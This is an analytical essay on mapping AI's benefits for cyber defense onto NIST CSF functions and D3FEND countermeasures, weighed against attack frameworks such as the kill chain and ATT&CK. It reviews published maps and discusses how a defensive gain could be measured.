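# Mapping AI's gains for cyber defense onto NIST CSF functions and MITRE D3FEND countermeasures

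## The frameworks for defense and attack, and why people want to pair them

Artificial intelligence helps both attackers and defenders of computer systems. Analysts who want to know which side gains more usually start from lists that security professionals wrote before anyone was asking about AI. The usual list for attacks gives the steps of an intrusion, while those for defense give either the kinds of work a security program has to do or the types of countermeasure available. A map of AI's defensive gains puts each improvement under a heading in one of the defensive lists, with a rough judgement of its size. Comparing that map with estimates of what AI does for attackers is harder, because the attack and defense lists are organized differently.

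### Two frameworks for defense

The Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body. Organizations use it to plan a security program and explain it to executives and suppliers. Version 2.0 (NIST, 2024) is a taxonomy of outcomes that an organization wants to achieve, and it leaves the organization to decide how to achieve them. The outcomes are arranged in three levels, with six functions divided into 22 categories and those categories into 106 subcategories. Each subcategory is a single outcome with its own code. For example, RS.MI-01 is the containment of incidents, which belongs to the category Incident Mitigation (RS.MI) within the function Respond (RS).

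| Function | What it covers | Subcategories | One example outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Strategy, policy, roles, oversight, supplier risk | 31 | Knowing the suppliers and ranking them by criticality (GV.SC-04) |
| Identify | Understanding assets and the risks to them | 21 | Keeping an inventory of hardware (ID.AM-01) |
| Protect | Safeguards that make harmful events rarer or milder | 22 | Authenticating users, services and hardware (PR.AA-03) |
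| Detect | Finding and analyzing possible attacks | 11 | Monitoring networks for potentially adverse events (DE.CM-01) |
| Respond | Acting on a detected incident | 13 | Containing incidents (RS.MI-01) |
| Recover | Restoring assets and operations | 8 | Checking restored assets and confirming normal operation (RC.RP-05) |

Govern has almost four times as many subcategories as Recover. NIST warns that the size and order of the framework's parts don't indicate their importance, so the number of subcategories that AI affects is, by itself, a poor measure of how much it helps.

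Version 1.1 had five functions and did not include Govern. According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, much of the old Identify function, including supply chain risk, moved into Govern. In a mapping based on version 1.1, some items that now belong to Govern therefore appear under Identify, and anyone comparing it with a newer mapping has to reassign those items first.

An organization using the CSF can make something close to a before-and-after comparison by writing a Current Profile, which records how far it achieves each outcome, and a Target Profile, which records where it wants to be. But the framework sets no unit for measuring how far an outcome is achieved. Its four Tiers, from Partial to Adaptive, grade the rigor of an organization's risk management practices, not the number of attacks it stops.

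D3FEND takes an engineering approach to defense. MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, built it with funding from the National Security Agency. According to MITRE's *About the D3FEND Knowledge Graph Project*, MITRE built it because practitioners need to know how a product addresses a threat and under what circumstances it would work, as well as which threats its seller claims it addresses. Kaloroumakis and Smith introduced the framework in the 2021 paper *Toward a Knowledge Graph of Cybersecurity Countermeasures*, which defines a countermeasure as "any process or technology developed to negate or offset offensive cyber activities". They judged the CSF to be broader than the attack models of the time but focused on activity and organization, with little about technology. They drew mostly on patents, including a sample of more than 500 from 2001 to 2018,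 and deliberately included approaches that nobody had yet put into practice. An entry in D3FEND is therefore evidence that somebody has designed a countermeasure, but not that anybody uses it.

D3FEND groups its techniques under seven tactics, which are the defender's purposes. *Model* covers learning what there is to defend, through inventories of assets and records of who has access to what. *Harden* makes a system harder to exploit, generally before it goes online, through measures such as multi-factor authentication and software updates. *Detect* covers spotting intruders and unauthorized activity, for example by comparing a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) with those of known malware. *Isolate* creates logical or physical barriers that leave an intruder fewer ways to gain further access. *Deceive* uses bait such as decoy passwords to lure attackers into an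 environment that the defender watches or controls. *Evict* removes attackers by locking accounts or ending sessions. *Restore*, which MITRE defines as returning the system to a better state, includes reissuing credentials and restoring databases. D3FEND also links these techniques to attack techniques through the digital artifacts that both involve, such as files and credentials.

Both frameworks use the term "Detect", but it means different things in each. In the CSF, it is a set of outcomes, one of which is declaring an incident when events meet the organization's criteria. D3FEND uses it for a set of technical methods, so it doesn't cover a duty manager's decision to declare an incident.

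### Two frameworks for attack

The best-known description of an intrusion as a sequence is the kill chain, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2020), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a paper first issued in 2011, developed at the defense contractor Lockheed Martin. They adapted it from US military targeting doctrine, where "chain" signifies that a failure at any one link interrupts the whole process. The seven phases run as follows:

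1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and picks targets.
2. Weaponization: the attacker packs an exploit and a remote-access program into something deliverable, such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target, by email attachment, website or USB stick.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs, usually through a software vulnerability.
5. Installation: a backdoor gives the attacker a lasting presence.
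6. Command and control: the compromised machine calls out to the attacker's server, and the attacker can now steer it by hand.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came to do, which is typically to steal data.

Hutchins and his co-authors already paired defense with attack in a matrix. Its rows are the seven phases, and its columns are six verbs from military doctrine: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive, destroy. In the exploitation row, host intrusion detection can detect the exploit, patching denies it, and a memory protection called data execution prevention can disrupt it once it starts. The cells list tools without figures for how well they work, and the "destroy" column is blank.

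ATT&CK, also from MITRE, is a catalog of what real attackers do. Its top level is again a set of tactics, but here a tactic is an attacker's goal, and the techniques below it are ways of reaching that goal. For company networks there are 15 tactics, among them Initial Access, Credential Access, Lateral Movement and Exfiltration. Version 20, released in October, has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). It also adds AI-enabled techniques and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Version 19, released in April, split the old tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE's *Updates*, 2026), so a table of AI's help to attackers that uses the older tactics no longer matches a current one row for row.

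### One intrusion, four descriptions

Suppose an attacker gets an accounts clerk's password. The attacker uses it to log in to the company's network, moves from the clerk's machine to a file server, and copies out the customer records. Some days later, the company notices and cleans up.

| Step | Kill chain phase | ATT&CK tactic | Some D3FEND countermeasures | Some CSF outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
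| Login with the stolen password | No exact fit; exploitation is nearest | Initial Access | Multi-factor authentication (Harden), decoy user credential (Deceive) | Authenticating users (PR.AA-03) |
| Spread to the file server | Actions on objectives | Lateral Movement | Network isolation (Isolate), session termination (Evict) | Monitoring networks (DE.CM-01), containing incidents (RS.MI-01) |
| Theft of the records | Actions on objectives | Collection, then Exfiltration | Decoy file (Deceive), file encryption (Harden) | Protecting stored data (PR.DS-01) |
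| Clean-up | None | None | Reissuing the credential (Restore) | Confirming normal operation (RC.RP-05) |

The kill chain fits the first step badly. Hutchins and colleagues describe an intrusion as the work of an aggressor who develops a payload to breach a trusted boundary, but an attacker with a working password needs no payload. They acknowledge that an attacker may exploit the users themselves, so exploitation is the closest phase, but weaponization and installation may have nothing to record. ATT&CK covers this case with a technique called Valid Accounts. An older MITRE guide to active defense lists it under Initial Access and suggests decoy accounts as one response.

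The spread is harder to detect than the table suggests. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reproduces ATT&CK's description of Lateral Movement. In that description, intruders may install their own remote-access tools, or they may use legitimate credentials with the operating system's built-in tools, which may be stealthier. In the clerk's case, there may be no malicious file for a scanner to find. The company has to notice that the clerk's account is somewhere it should not be, or have already blocked it from getting there. MITRE's *Network Isolation* entry covers the second approach, which keeps machines away from network resources they do not need.

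The kill chain's seventh phase, actions on objectives, covers both the spread and the theft, whereas ATT&CK has three tactics for the same events. Estimating AI's help to attackers by phase therefore produces a single figure for everything that happens after the attacker is established inside, even though the three figures from an estimate by tactic could easily differ a great deal. An analyst who estimates by stage needs to say which framework's stages they are using.

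### Work that never stops, and steps that come in order

NIST says organizations should address all the CSF functions concurrently, and it draws them as a wheel with Govern at the center. Govern, Identify, Protect and Detect go on continuously, while organizations keep Respond and Recover ready at all times and carry them out when incidents occur. It is therefore a mistake to match the functions in order to attack stages such as reconnaissance and weaponization. The mistake is easy to make because the sequence from Identify to Recover looks like a timeline.

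An attack does have an order. Hutchins and colleagues point out that a defender who catches an intruder at one phase can assume that the earlier phases have already succeeded. (ATT&CK's tactics are looser, since an intruder can steal a second password on the file server and start moving again.)

In the clerk's case, the company's network monitoring was running before the password leaked and continued through the login, the spread and the copying, so one CSF outcome applies to three attack stages. A single stage can also involve several CSF functions. The spread involves Protect, because somebody set the account's permissions months earlier, as well as Detect and Respond. The hardware inventory helps with every stage but isn't specific to any of them, and recovery begins after the last attack stage. If AI improves the monitoring, an analyst who credits the whole improvement to each stage counts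 it three times, and an analyst who credits it to one stage has to choose which.

### The offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance, a term from the study of war, is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend, given the available technology. The common view is that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, because defenders have to close every hole to keep out an attacker who needs only one.

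Hutchins and colleagues reject this view. They argue that the attacker, not the defender, has to get everything right, because one mitigation anywhere breaks the chain, and that aggressors have "no inherent advantage over defenders". An attacker with a 90 percent chance of success at each of seven independent phases gets through all seven just under half the time, and never does if the defender reliably blocks one phase. But attackers can try again. If each attempt has only a 5 percent chance of working, fifty independent attempts give the attacker about a 92 percent chance of at least one success. The kill chain argument is right about a single attempt along a single route, while the common view is right about many attempts along many routes.

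The paper argues that persistent attackers expose themselves through repeated attempts, and illustrates this with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December, the defenders block the delivery and find a previously unknown exploit when they examine what they caught. In March, the attacker returns with new packaging and delivery infrastructure that get past the earlier defenses, but reuses the exploit. By June, the defenders have detections and mitigations at every phase from weaponization to command and control. The example is an illustration, not a measurement, and it depends on the paper's stated premise that attackers have to reuse tools and infrastructure for their intrusions to be economical.

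AI could affect that premise in two opposing ways. If it makes new malware and infrastructure easy enough to produce for every attempt, attackers have less reason to reuse anything, and what a defender learns from one attack becomes less useful within months. If it also lets defenders extract the telltale signs of a failed attack and use them within minutes, attackers have less time to reuse their tools, which strengthens the defender's side of the argument. Nobody can tell from the logic alone which effect is larger.

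Suppose an analyst estimates attacker uplift, the improvement AI brings compared with the same attacker without it, and finds that AI halves the time needed for reconnaissance. The analyst can't tell from that figure whether companies are now easier to rob, since AI may have changed the defense as well. The analyst wants a matching figure for defense against reconnaissance, but the CSF isn't organized by stage of attack. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) is about safety at companies that build the most capable AI models, but its comparison of framework types applies here too. Frameworks organized by function, like the CSF, can make it difficult to "evaluate coverage of threats", while frameworks organized by threat, like ATT&CK, cover only adversaries. The paper recommends using such approaches together. According to a description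 by SIWPS, Columbia University's institute of war and peace studies, an article by the security scholar Jason Healey does this for AI with the CSF and the kill chain.

Putting two tables next to each other is easier than comparing their entries. Suppose AI cuts the time the clerk's attacker needs to reach the file server from four hours to one, and the time the company's analysts need to assess an alert from thirty minutes to ten. Subtracting one time saving from the other yields nothing useful. The company needs somebody to lock the account before the records leave, which depends on whether there was an alert, how long it sat in a queue, and whether the analyst on duty had the authority to lock the account. A net balance for that stage would require expressing both changes as effects on the same outcome, such as the chance that the records get out. The question is whether the existing evidence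 allows attacker uplift, estimated by stage, and defensive gain, listed by function or countermeasure, to be expressed this way.

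## What existing maps of AI in cyber defense record

Several published maps sort AI's uses in defense by function. One of them, in Healey's *The impact of artificial intelligence on cyber offence and defence* (2023), pairs the CSF with the kill chain. An entry in such a map can mean different things. Suppose an entry under Respond reads "AI ejects intruders automatically". It could mean that AI might do this some day, that companies should try it, or that they should prioritize it. It could also mean that some companies tried it and removed intruders six hours sooner than they would have otherwise. Only this last meaning describes a defensive gain, which is an improvement in a stated security outcome compared with the same defender without that AI.

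Healey's tables and guidance from four governments' cyber agencies list possible uses for AI. An official US draft assigns priorities, and an academic framework matches types of AI agent to functions. None of these sources has a column for measured effects.

### Healey's two lists of possibilities

In October 2023, Healey published one table for offense and one for defense. The defensive table has a row for each function of CSF 1.1, the current version at the time, so it has no row for Govern.

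| CSF function | What AI might do for defenders | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Inventory devices and software quickly; map suppliers and their weak points; find software vulnerabilities at speed and scale | 3 |
| Protect | Reduce the need for trained defenders; reduce the skill they need; patch software and its dependencies automatically | 3 |
| Detect | Spot attempted intrusions quickly in large volumes of data, with few false alarms | 1 |
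| Respond | Track intruders through logs; eject them automatically; take malware apart faster; cut the false alarms that people have to follow up | 4 |
| Recover | Rebuild systems and restore data automatically, with little downtime | 1 |

The offensive table follows the kill chain, with three phases merged into one row.

| Kill chain phase | What AI might do for attackers | Entries |
|---|---|---|
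| Reconnaissance | Find, buy and use stolen credentials; find every target with a given flaw, or an obscure fact about one target; find suppliers that offer a way in; help criminal brokers collect stolen credentials faster | 4 |
| Weaponization | Find vulnerabilities and write exploits; disguise malware better; write phishing emails in an executive's style; fake executives' voices and faces | 4 |
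| Delivery, exploitation and installation | Hold convincing conversations with people at many organizations at once, to get them to install malware; generate fake attack traffic as a distraction | 2 |
| Command and control | Gain privileges and spread through a network faster; direct vast numbers of compromised machines; let malware act without instructions | 3 |
| Actions on objectives | Copy data out in a less noticeable pattern; pick out, translate and summarize the data worth having | 2 |

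The headings describe these as ways AI "might radically improve" each side, so every entry is a possibility, with no estimate of its probability, size or date. The lack of estimates matters more in 2026 than it did in 2023, because some of the possibilities have since been realized and readers can't tell which from the tables.

The totals of 12 entries for defense and 15 for offense depend on how finely the entries are divided, so they don't show that attackers gain more. Fewer false alarms appear under both Detect and Respond, and two of the reconnaissance entries concern stolen credentials. Merging each pair gives 11 and 14. Also merging the entries on needing fewer defenders and needing less skilled ones gives 10 and 14. The entries also differ greatly in importance. If automatic patching worked promptly on every company's software, a large part of the weaponization row would lose its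 value, yet patching counts as one entry, the same as translating stolen documents.

Comparing the tables row by row is no better, since each has five rows only because the older CSF had five functions and Healey merged three phases. The last row pairs Recover with actions on objectives, but both of the attacker's entries there are about stealing and using data, not damage that a defender could undo. In the case of the accounts clerk whose stolen password gave an intruder the customer records, AI could rebuild the file server in minutes, but the intruder would still have the records.

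Some entries directly oppose each other, though their rows don't line up. Better-disguised malware (weaponization) and faster malware analysis (Respond) both affect how long an analyst needs to understand a sample. Fake attack traffic (delivery) and fewer false alarms (Detect and Respond) both affect the share of queued alerts that deserve attention. Faster spread through a network (command and control) and automatic ejection (Respond) both affect how far an intruder gets. In each case an analyst could, in principle, measure the quantity with AI used by neither side, by one side and by both. Healey gives no such measurements, but the tables are a decent guide to which ones would be worth making.

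Authors can define the same kill chain phase differently. Healey places an attacker's spread through a network under command and control, whereas Lockheed Martin's original account of the kill chain places it under actions on objectives. Two analysts who both estimate AI's gains by kill chain phase could therefore record the same improvement under different phases.

### The same use under different functions

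The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* gives a longer and more cautious list. New Zealand's page for the guidance, NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026), is dated 12 August and lists the Canadian, British and New Zealand cyber security centers as co-authors. The agencies sort the uses by the functions of Australia's Information Security Manual, which have the same names as the six CSF 2.0 functions. They list 37 uses: five for Govern, six for Identify, five for Protect, six for Detect, seven for Respond and eight for Recover. They don't score any of the uses, and they begin each function's list with the words "AI may support organisations to".

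The guidance has no subcategory codes, so readers have to work out which CSF outcome each use belongs to. Comparing it with Healey's table shows how much mappings can differ, even at the level of functions.

| Use of AI | Healey | Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Identify | Protect (scanning source code) and Identify (linking minor flaws into attack paths) |
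| Patching | Protect (automatic) | Identify (deciding what to patch first) |
| Examining suppliers | Identify | Govern and Identify |
| Reducing false alarms | Detect and Respond | Detect |
| Removing intruders | Respond (automatic) | Respond (with human oversight of high-impact decisions) |
| Restoring systems | Recover (automatic) | Recover (with human approval for irreversible changes) |

Part of the difference over suppliers arises because CSF 2.0 moved supply chain risk into Govern. The rest is a matter of judgement. An analyst who adds up AI's help to Protect from the two sources would count automatic patching from one and code scanning from the other, and might take this as agreement that Protect gains a lot.

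Recover has eight of the 37 uses in the guidance, more than any other function, up from one of 12 in Healey's table. This increase doesn't show that AI became much better at recovery between 2023 and 2026. Two of the eight uses are for recovering the AI itself: returning a compromised model to an earlier version, and checking that a model behaves as expected before switching it back on. These limit a risk that AI introduces, so they shouldn't be counted as gains over the same company without AI. The same applies to two of the six Detect uses, which concern attacks on AI systems or misuse of them.

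The last two rows of the table differ in substance. Healey imagines AI ejecting attackers "wherever found, at speed". The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want a person to approve any action that is high-impact or changes the state of a system, which seems to include locking the clerk's account. AI might assess the alert in minutes, but if it arrives at three in the morning, the company may wait most of the night for somebody to approve the lock. Automatic ejection and proposed ejection could have very different effects on whether the records get out, but both would appear in a map as "AI helps with Respond".

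The agencies also point out that finding vulnerabilities doesn't strengthen security unless someone decides which ones matter and fixes them. Similarly, many entries in lists of AI uses describe an output, such as an inventory, a ranking or a draft report, and the effect on security depends on what people do with it. The guidance illustrates the benefits with short scenarios. In one, a security operations center (the team that watches for attacks) at an invented organization uses AI to sort its alerts, and its analysts respond faster to the most critical threats, but the scenario gives no response times.

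### NIST's priorities

A map with numbers in its cells looks more promising. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, produced one for NIST, which released it as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025. It is a Community Profile, meaning an application of the CSF to the shared concerns of a group of organizations. It goes through every subcategory of CSF 2.0 and treats each under three headings, which it calls Focus Areas:

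- *Secure* is about protecting the organization's own AI systems, including their data and supply chains.
- *Defend* is about using AI for defense, along with the difficulties of doing so.
- *Thwart* is about withstanding attacks in which the attacker uses AI.

If the clerk's company buys an AI tool that sorts alerts, keeping intruders from tampering with it falls under Secure, and using it to catch them falls under Defend. Teaching the clerk to be suspicious of a fluent, AI-written email asking for a password falls under Thwart.

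Every subcategory gets a proposed priority from 1 to 3 in each Focus Area. A 1 (High) marks the outcomes most critical to that area, which organizations should usually address first, followed by those marked 2 (Moderate). Outcomes marked 3 (Foundational) are generally important but may be less urgent, though Megas and colleagues insist that "Foundational" doesn't mean low priority. They call assigning priorities "a subjective exercise" based on field observations, expert judgement or both.

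Since Defend and Thwart share the same rows and the same scale, it is tempting to subtract one from the other and call the result a net balance. But Thwart doesn't record attacker uplift. For the outcome of setting the organization's risk appetite and tolerance (GV.RM-02), Defend has a 2 and Thwart has a 1. This means that, in the drafters' judgement, revising those statements matters more for withstanding AI-enabled attacks than for using AI in defense. It gives no information about how much better attackers have become. (The numbers are also ranks, so the distance between a 1 and a 2 has no fixed size.)

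The Defend column would still be useful if it showed where AI helps defenders most. Defend is the only Focus Area with a field for "sample opportunities", which are ways AI could help achieve the outcome. The drafters omit this field where they see no opportunities. A second field, "considerations", lists things to take care of when using AI. Some rows from the Govern table show how the priorities relate to the two fields.

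| CSF outcome | Defend priority | Opportunity for AI | Consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing legal and contractual requirements (GV.OC-03) | 1 | Summarize requirements, speed up policy writing, find and correct non-compliance | Handle logs and sensitive data in line with privacy obligations |
| Understanding the services that outsiders depend on (GV.OC-04) | 1 | None listed | Explain how AI-enabled defenses support those services |
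| Understanding the services the organization depends on (GV.OC-05) | 2 | None listed | Know which defenses rely on AI, and have people check its output |
| Agreeing on risk management objectives (GV.RM-01) | 2 | Give early warning of vulnerabilities, help rank defensive actions | Standard practices apply |
| Setting risk appetite and tolerance (GV.RM-02) | 2 | None listed | Add AI's own risks to the statements, and update them regularly |
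| Understanding the organization's mission (GV.OC-01) | 3 | Standard practices apply | Standard practices apply |

The first two outcomes both have the highest priority, but only one comes with a list of things AI could do. For GV.RM-02, the advice under Defend repeats the advice under Secure word for word, and that advice is about the risks of having AI at all.

NIST (2026) explained the pattern in a discussion essay for a public working session in April. In Defend, the priority depends only on the considerations, not the opportunities. A 1 therefore means something closer to "take care here" than to "AI helps most here", and a chart of the CSF shaded by Defend priority would not show AI's gains for defenders. The draft doesn't follow this rule everywhere. GV.RM-01 has a 2 although its consideration is only that standard practices apply, so either the opportunity was taken into account or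 the row omits the reason for the 2.

The phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" is also easy to misread. It means that the drafters found no special considerations and that an organization's existing security program is enough. AI may still be useful for the outcome. In GV.RM-01, for example, the phrase appears next to an opportunity, so the phrase alone doesn't justify a zero if the draft is turned into scores. Commenters found the phrase ambiguous, and NIST would prefer "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified".

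In the general description of Defend, Megas and colleagues suggest uses of AI beyond Govern. AI could forecast when equipment will reach the end of its life, which in CSF terms helps with Identify. It could manage configuration drift, the gradual departure of systems from their approved settings (Protect), and separate real threats from noise (Detect). It could also lock systems down during an attack (Respond) and help decide which systems to restore first (Recover). The suggestion closest to a measurable outcome is that AI could reduce the rates of false positives (harmless events that a tool flags as attacks) and false negatives (attacks that it misses), but the description has no figures for either rate.

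The draft deliberately leaves "AI" undefined and covers everything from expert systems and anomaly detection to language models and agents. This breadth suits guidance that NIST wants to last, but it makes the draft harder to use as a map of gains. A company that has run an anomaly detector for ten years already uses AI in this sense, so the entry for anomaly detection doesn't show whether a new model would improve on the old detector.

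### The argument for dropping the priorities

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft. Many readers found the priorities unclear. Some wanted the levels renamed or another level added. Others asked how the drafters had arrived at the numbers, or what it meant for the same outcome to have different priorities in different Focus Areas.

NIST set out four options in its essay. The first is to keep three priority levels and define them better. The second is to add a fourth level for work that has to come first. The third is to replace the priorities with a scale of minimal, significant and substantial that shows how far the considerations for AI differ from those of traditional cybersecurity. The fourth, which NIST prefers, is to remove the priorities and keep the opportunities, considerations and references.

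NIST's main reason against a single ranking of priorities is that the Profile's audience is too broad. A hospital, a shop and a power company use AI differently and under different rules. An organization may also be using another Community Profile with its own priorities and would have to reconcile the two. If organizations in the same sector reconciled them differently, they would lose the common language that profiles are meant to provide. NIST also expects priorities to go out of date quickly as AI changes, and notes that two of its other technology profiles, for satellite networks and for positioning and timing services, have no priorities.

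Two further reasons concern how people would read the numbers. One is the confusion over whether a Defend priority reflects considerations, opportunities or both. The other is that security teams may use the Profile to justify their budgets, so a team that urgently needs to work on an outcome could struggle to get funding for it if the Profile ranks it lowest priority.

The case for removing the priorities seems strong, at least for readers interested in defensive gains. The priorities never measured those gains, and NIST would keep the text about opportunities, which is the part of Defend that describes what AI could improve. The third option wouldn't have helped either, because readers can't tell how much AI improves results from how much it changes a security practice or how unusual the advice on using it safely is.

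The priorities were on the agenda of NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) on 28 April (COI is the project's "community of interest"). Megas, Cuthill and colleagues' *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (2026), published in August, covers a January meeting about the draft. According to NIST, the meeting's themes included the Profile's stability over time and the opportunities for AI-enabled defense.

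When NIST released the preliminary draft in December 2025, it planned to follow it with an initial public draft in 2026. In mid-November 2026, the project's page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no newer draft. The page now calls the project the *Cyber SI Profile* and has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most of its text. The scope appears to be the same, as the page describes "Generative SI" as systems that generate text, images and video. Readers looking for the next version may need to search under both names. The priority numbers in the current draft are provisional, and NIST would prefer to delete them.

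### Matching kinds of agent to functions

*A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (Malatji, 2025) starts from kinds of AI agent, whereas the other maps start from security work and identify where AI might fit. An agent here is software that perceives its surroundings and acts toward a goal with some independence. The paper's central matrix pairs four kinds of agent with the six CSF 2.0 functions. Reactive agents respond directly to events. Cognitive agents plan and reason over several steps. Hybrid agents combine the two, usually in layers, and learning agents adjust their behavior as they get new data or feedback.

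Each of the 24 cells describes in words, without scores or ranks, what that kind of agent would contribute. In the Respond row, a reactive agent blocks an address or isolates a machine instantly but with little foresight. A cognitive agent coordinates a multi-step plan and considers the longer-term effects on the company's systems. A hybrid agent quarantines at once and then follows policy, and a learning agent uses each incident to improve its response to the next. The hybrid column may look best in every row mostly because a hybrid agent, by definition, has the strengths of both reactive and cognitive agents, whatever it costs to build and run.

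Most of the matrix's cells follow from the definitions of the agent types. Malatji took the properties and types of agents from a review of 35 publications and had ChatGPT 4.5 sort the types into categories. A reactive agent is defined as one that responds to events immediately, so the matrix lists it as providing immediate containment. That entry required no observation of an agent at work, and it would be the same whether a trial found that instant containment works well or that it locks out so many legitimate employees that the company switches it off.

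Malatji calls the exercise a "conceptual validation". It covers the second and third of the framework's six main stages, which involve matching agents' properties to security tasks and judging which architectures suit them. The fourth stage, choosing performance measures, is the first in which a defensive gain could appear. The abstract describes links to each subcategory, but the matrix stops at functions. The Respond function, for example, includes both containing an incident and telling the right people about it, and an agent that is good at one could be useless at the other.

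Malatji also reviewed earlier work and found only three studies that combined cybersecurity, AI agents and the CSF. In the largest, Kaur and colleagues sorted 236 uses of AI by CSF 1.1 function. Such a count can show which functions researchers have studied most. They may have focused on a function because AI helps a lot there, or because there is plenty of public data to train models on.

Like the other three maps, the matrix uses functions as its rows rather than D3FEND's countermeasures, which limits what an analyst can learn from its entries about a particular attack. "Automated containment" could mean locking the clerk's account, ending the current session or cutting the clerk's machine off from the network. If the company cuts off the machine, the intruder can still use the password elsewhere. If it locks the account, the password stops working, but any remote-access tool the intruder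 has installed may keep running. D3FEND lists such measures separately, so anyone making a map with countermeasures as its rows would at least have to choose among them.

Malatji acknowledges that the framework "lacks empirical validation" in realistic environments. According to the paper, pilot studies would have to measure, among other things, how often an agent raises a false alarm and how long it takes on average to respond during a real attack.

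## Defining a defensive gain and choosing a scale

To score a defensive gain, an analyst has to compare a defender with and without AI. The analyst must first choose the defender, the AI system, the baseline, the outcome, the period and a way to measure cost.

### Six choices before scoring

The choice of defender can matter as much as the choice of AI. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gives organizations that maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source projects. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), maintainers had patched 75 of the roughly 530 high- or critical-severity flaws it had reported to them. Companies using a different Anthropic tool on their own code had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.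 The counts aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic gives no severities for the second. But Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to the fact that companies can fix their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process.

The description of the AI system should include its version and its permissions. Anthropic says many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws but not the most sophisticated ones, so a score for Mythos Preview doesn't apply to a company without access to it. A system that can lock the clerk's account by itself should also have a different score from one that must wait for approval.

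The baseline is usually a defender who already has some tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an AI company that measures attacker uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools", using controlled trials of people with and without access to a model. The same design works for defenders. A company that already has an anomaly detector should include it in the baseline, so that the old detector's alerts don't count as gains from the new system.

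The outcome has to be specific enough that two people would agree on whether it happened. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) ran contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems, and found that how effective the defense was depended on what counted as success. For example, a patch that kept an intruder out but took the service offline would count as a success if the outcome measured was blocked attacks, but not if it was a working service.

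Gains can also change over time. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), AI review of new code gave defenders only a small advantage at the time, because most of the code in use was already written. The paper forecasts that the advantage will grow as AI helps design software from the start. Two analysts could therefore score the same gain differently, without either being wrong, if one considers a single year and the other considers ten.

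The simplest way to account for cost is to give the defender in the baseline the same budget. If an AI system costs the clerk's company $100,000 a year, including the time staff spend checking its output, the company in the baseline could spend that money on a night-shift analyst or multi-factor authentication. The AI system may be better than doing nothing but no better than these alternatives. If nobody has made that comparison, the person assessing the gain can still report it alongside the system's cost.

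### Test results, benefits in use and effects on intrusions

People use the phrase "AI improves defense" for three different quantities:

- *Test ability* is what a model can do on a set task, such as finding flaws in a piece of code.
- *Benefit in use* is what a deployed system changes for the people who use it, such as the number of flaws they fix or the minutes they spend on an alert.
- *Security effect* is the change in intrusions or losses.

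Better AI performance on tests is a defensive gain only when it improves an outcome that defenders care about. A benefit in practical use can count as a defensive gain if the stated outcome is, for example, the time taken to contain an intruder, but containing intruders faster doesn't establish that fewer records are stolen.

AI models, for example, have become better at finding software flaws in tests without a visible effect on security. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview reported 6,202 flaws that it rated serious. Reviewers, most of them at independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 90.6 percent were real and 62.4 percent were serious.

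The benefit in use was smaller, at least at first, as the 75 patches show. Anthropic gives three reasons for the low number. Maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before its disclosure, and some patches probably went uncounted. Many maintainers also had more reports than they could handle, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

*The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, by the security company VulnCheck (2026), identified 495 published flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 percent of the number published. Among flaws that people had discovered using AI tools, attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3 percent. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* summarizes the data as showing that these flaws were no more or less likely to be exploited than others. If AI were helping defenders fix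 flaws before attackers reached them, these flaws should have been exploited less often.

This is weak evidence that AI flaw-finding has no security effect. With only fourteen cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.2 percent. The period also ended less than three months after the Glasswing announcement, and conditions may already be changing. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reported that AI was measurably changing the pace of vulnerability discovery and exploitation.

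In the same data, the share of published flaws with new evidence of exploitation fell from 1.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 1.4 percent a year later. This drop shouldn't go into a map as a gain, because the share falls whenever researchers publish more flaws, even if attackers exploit as many as before.

Counts of intrusions have the opposite problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a rise in observed attacks could come from AI helping attackers or from better detection. If the clerk's company buys a good monitoring system, it may well record more intrusions the next year simply because it notices ones it would have missed before. Measures that don't depend on the defender's ability to detect intrusions, such as customer records turning up for sale, are safer for judging a security effect.

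### What each kind of scale allows

After choosing a quantity, the analyst needs a scale for it. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by what can be done to their numbers without losing information, and three of its types are relevant here.

An *ordinal* scale gives only an order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, and a rating of low, medium or high is another. Any numbers that keep the same order can replace the original ones.

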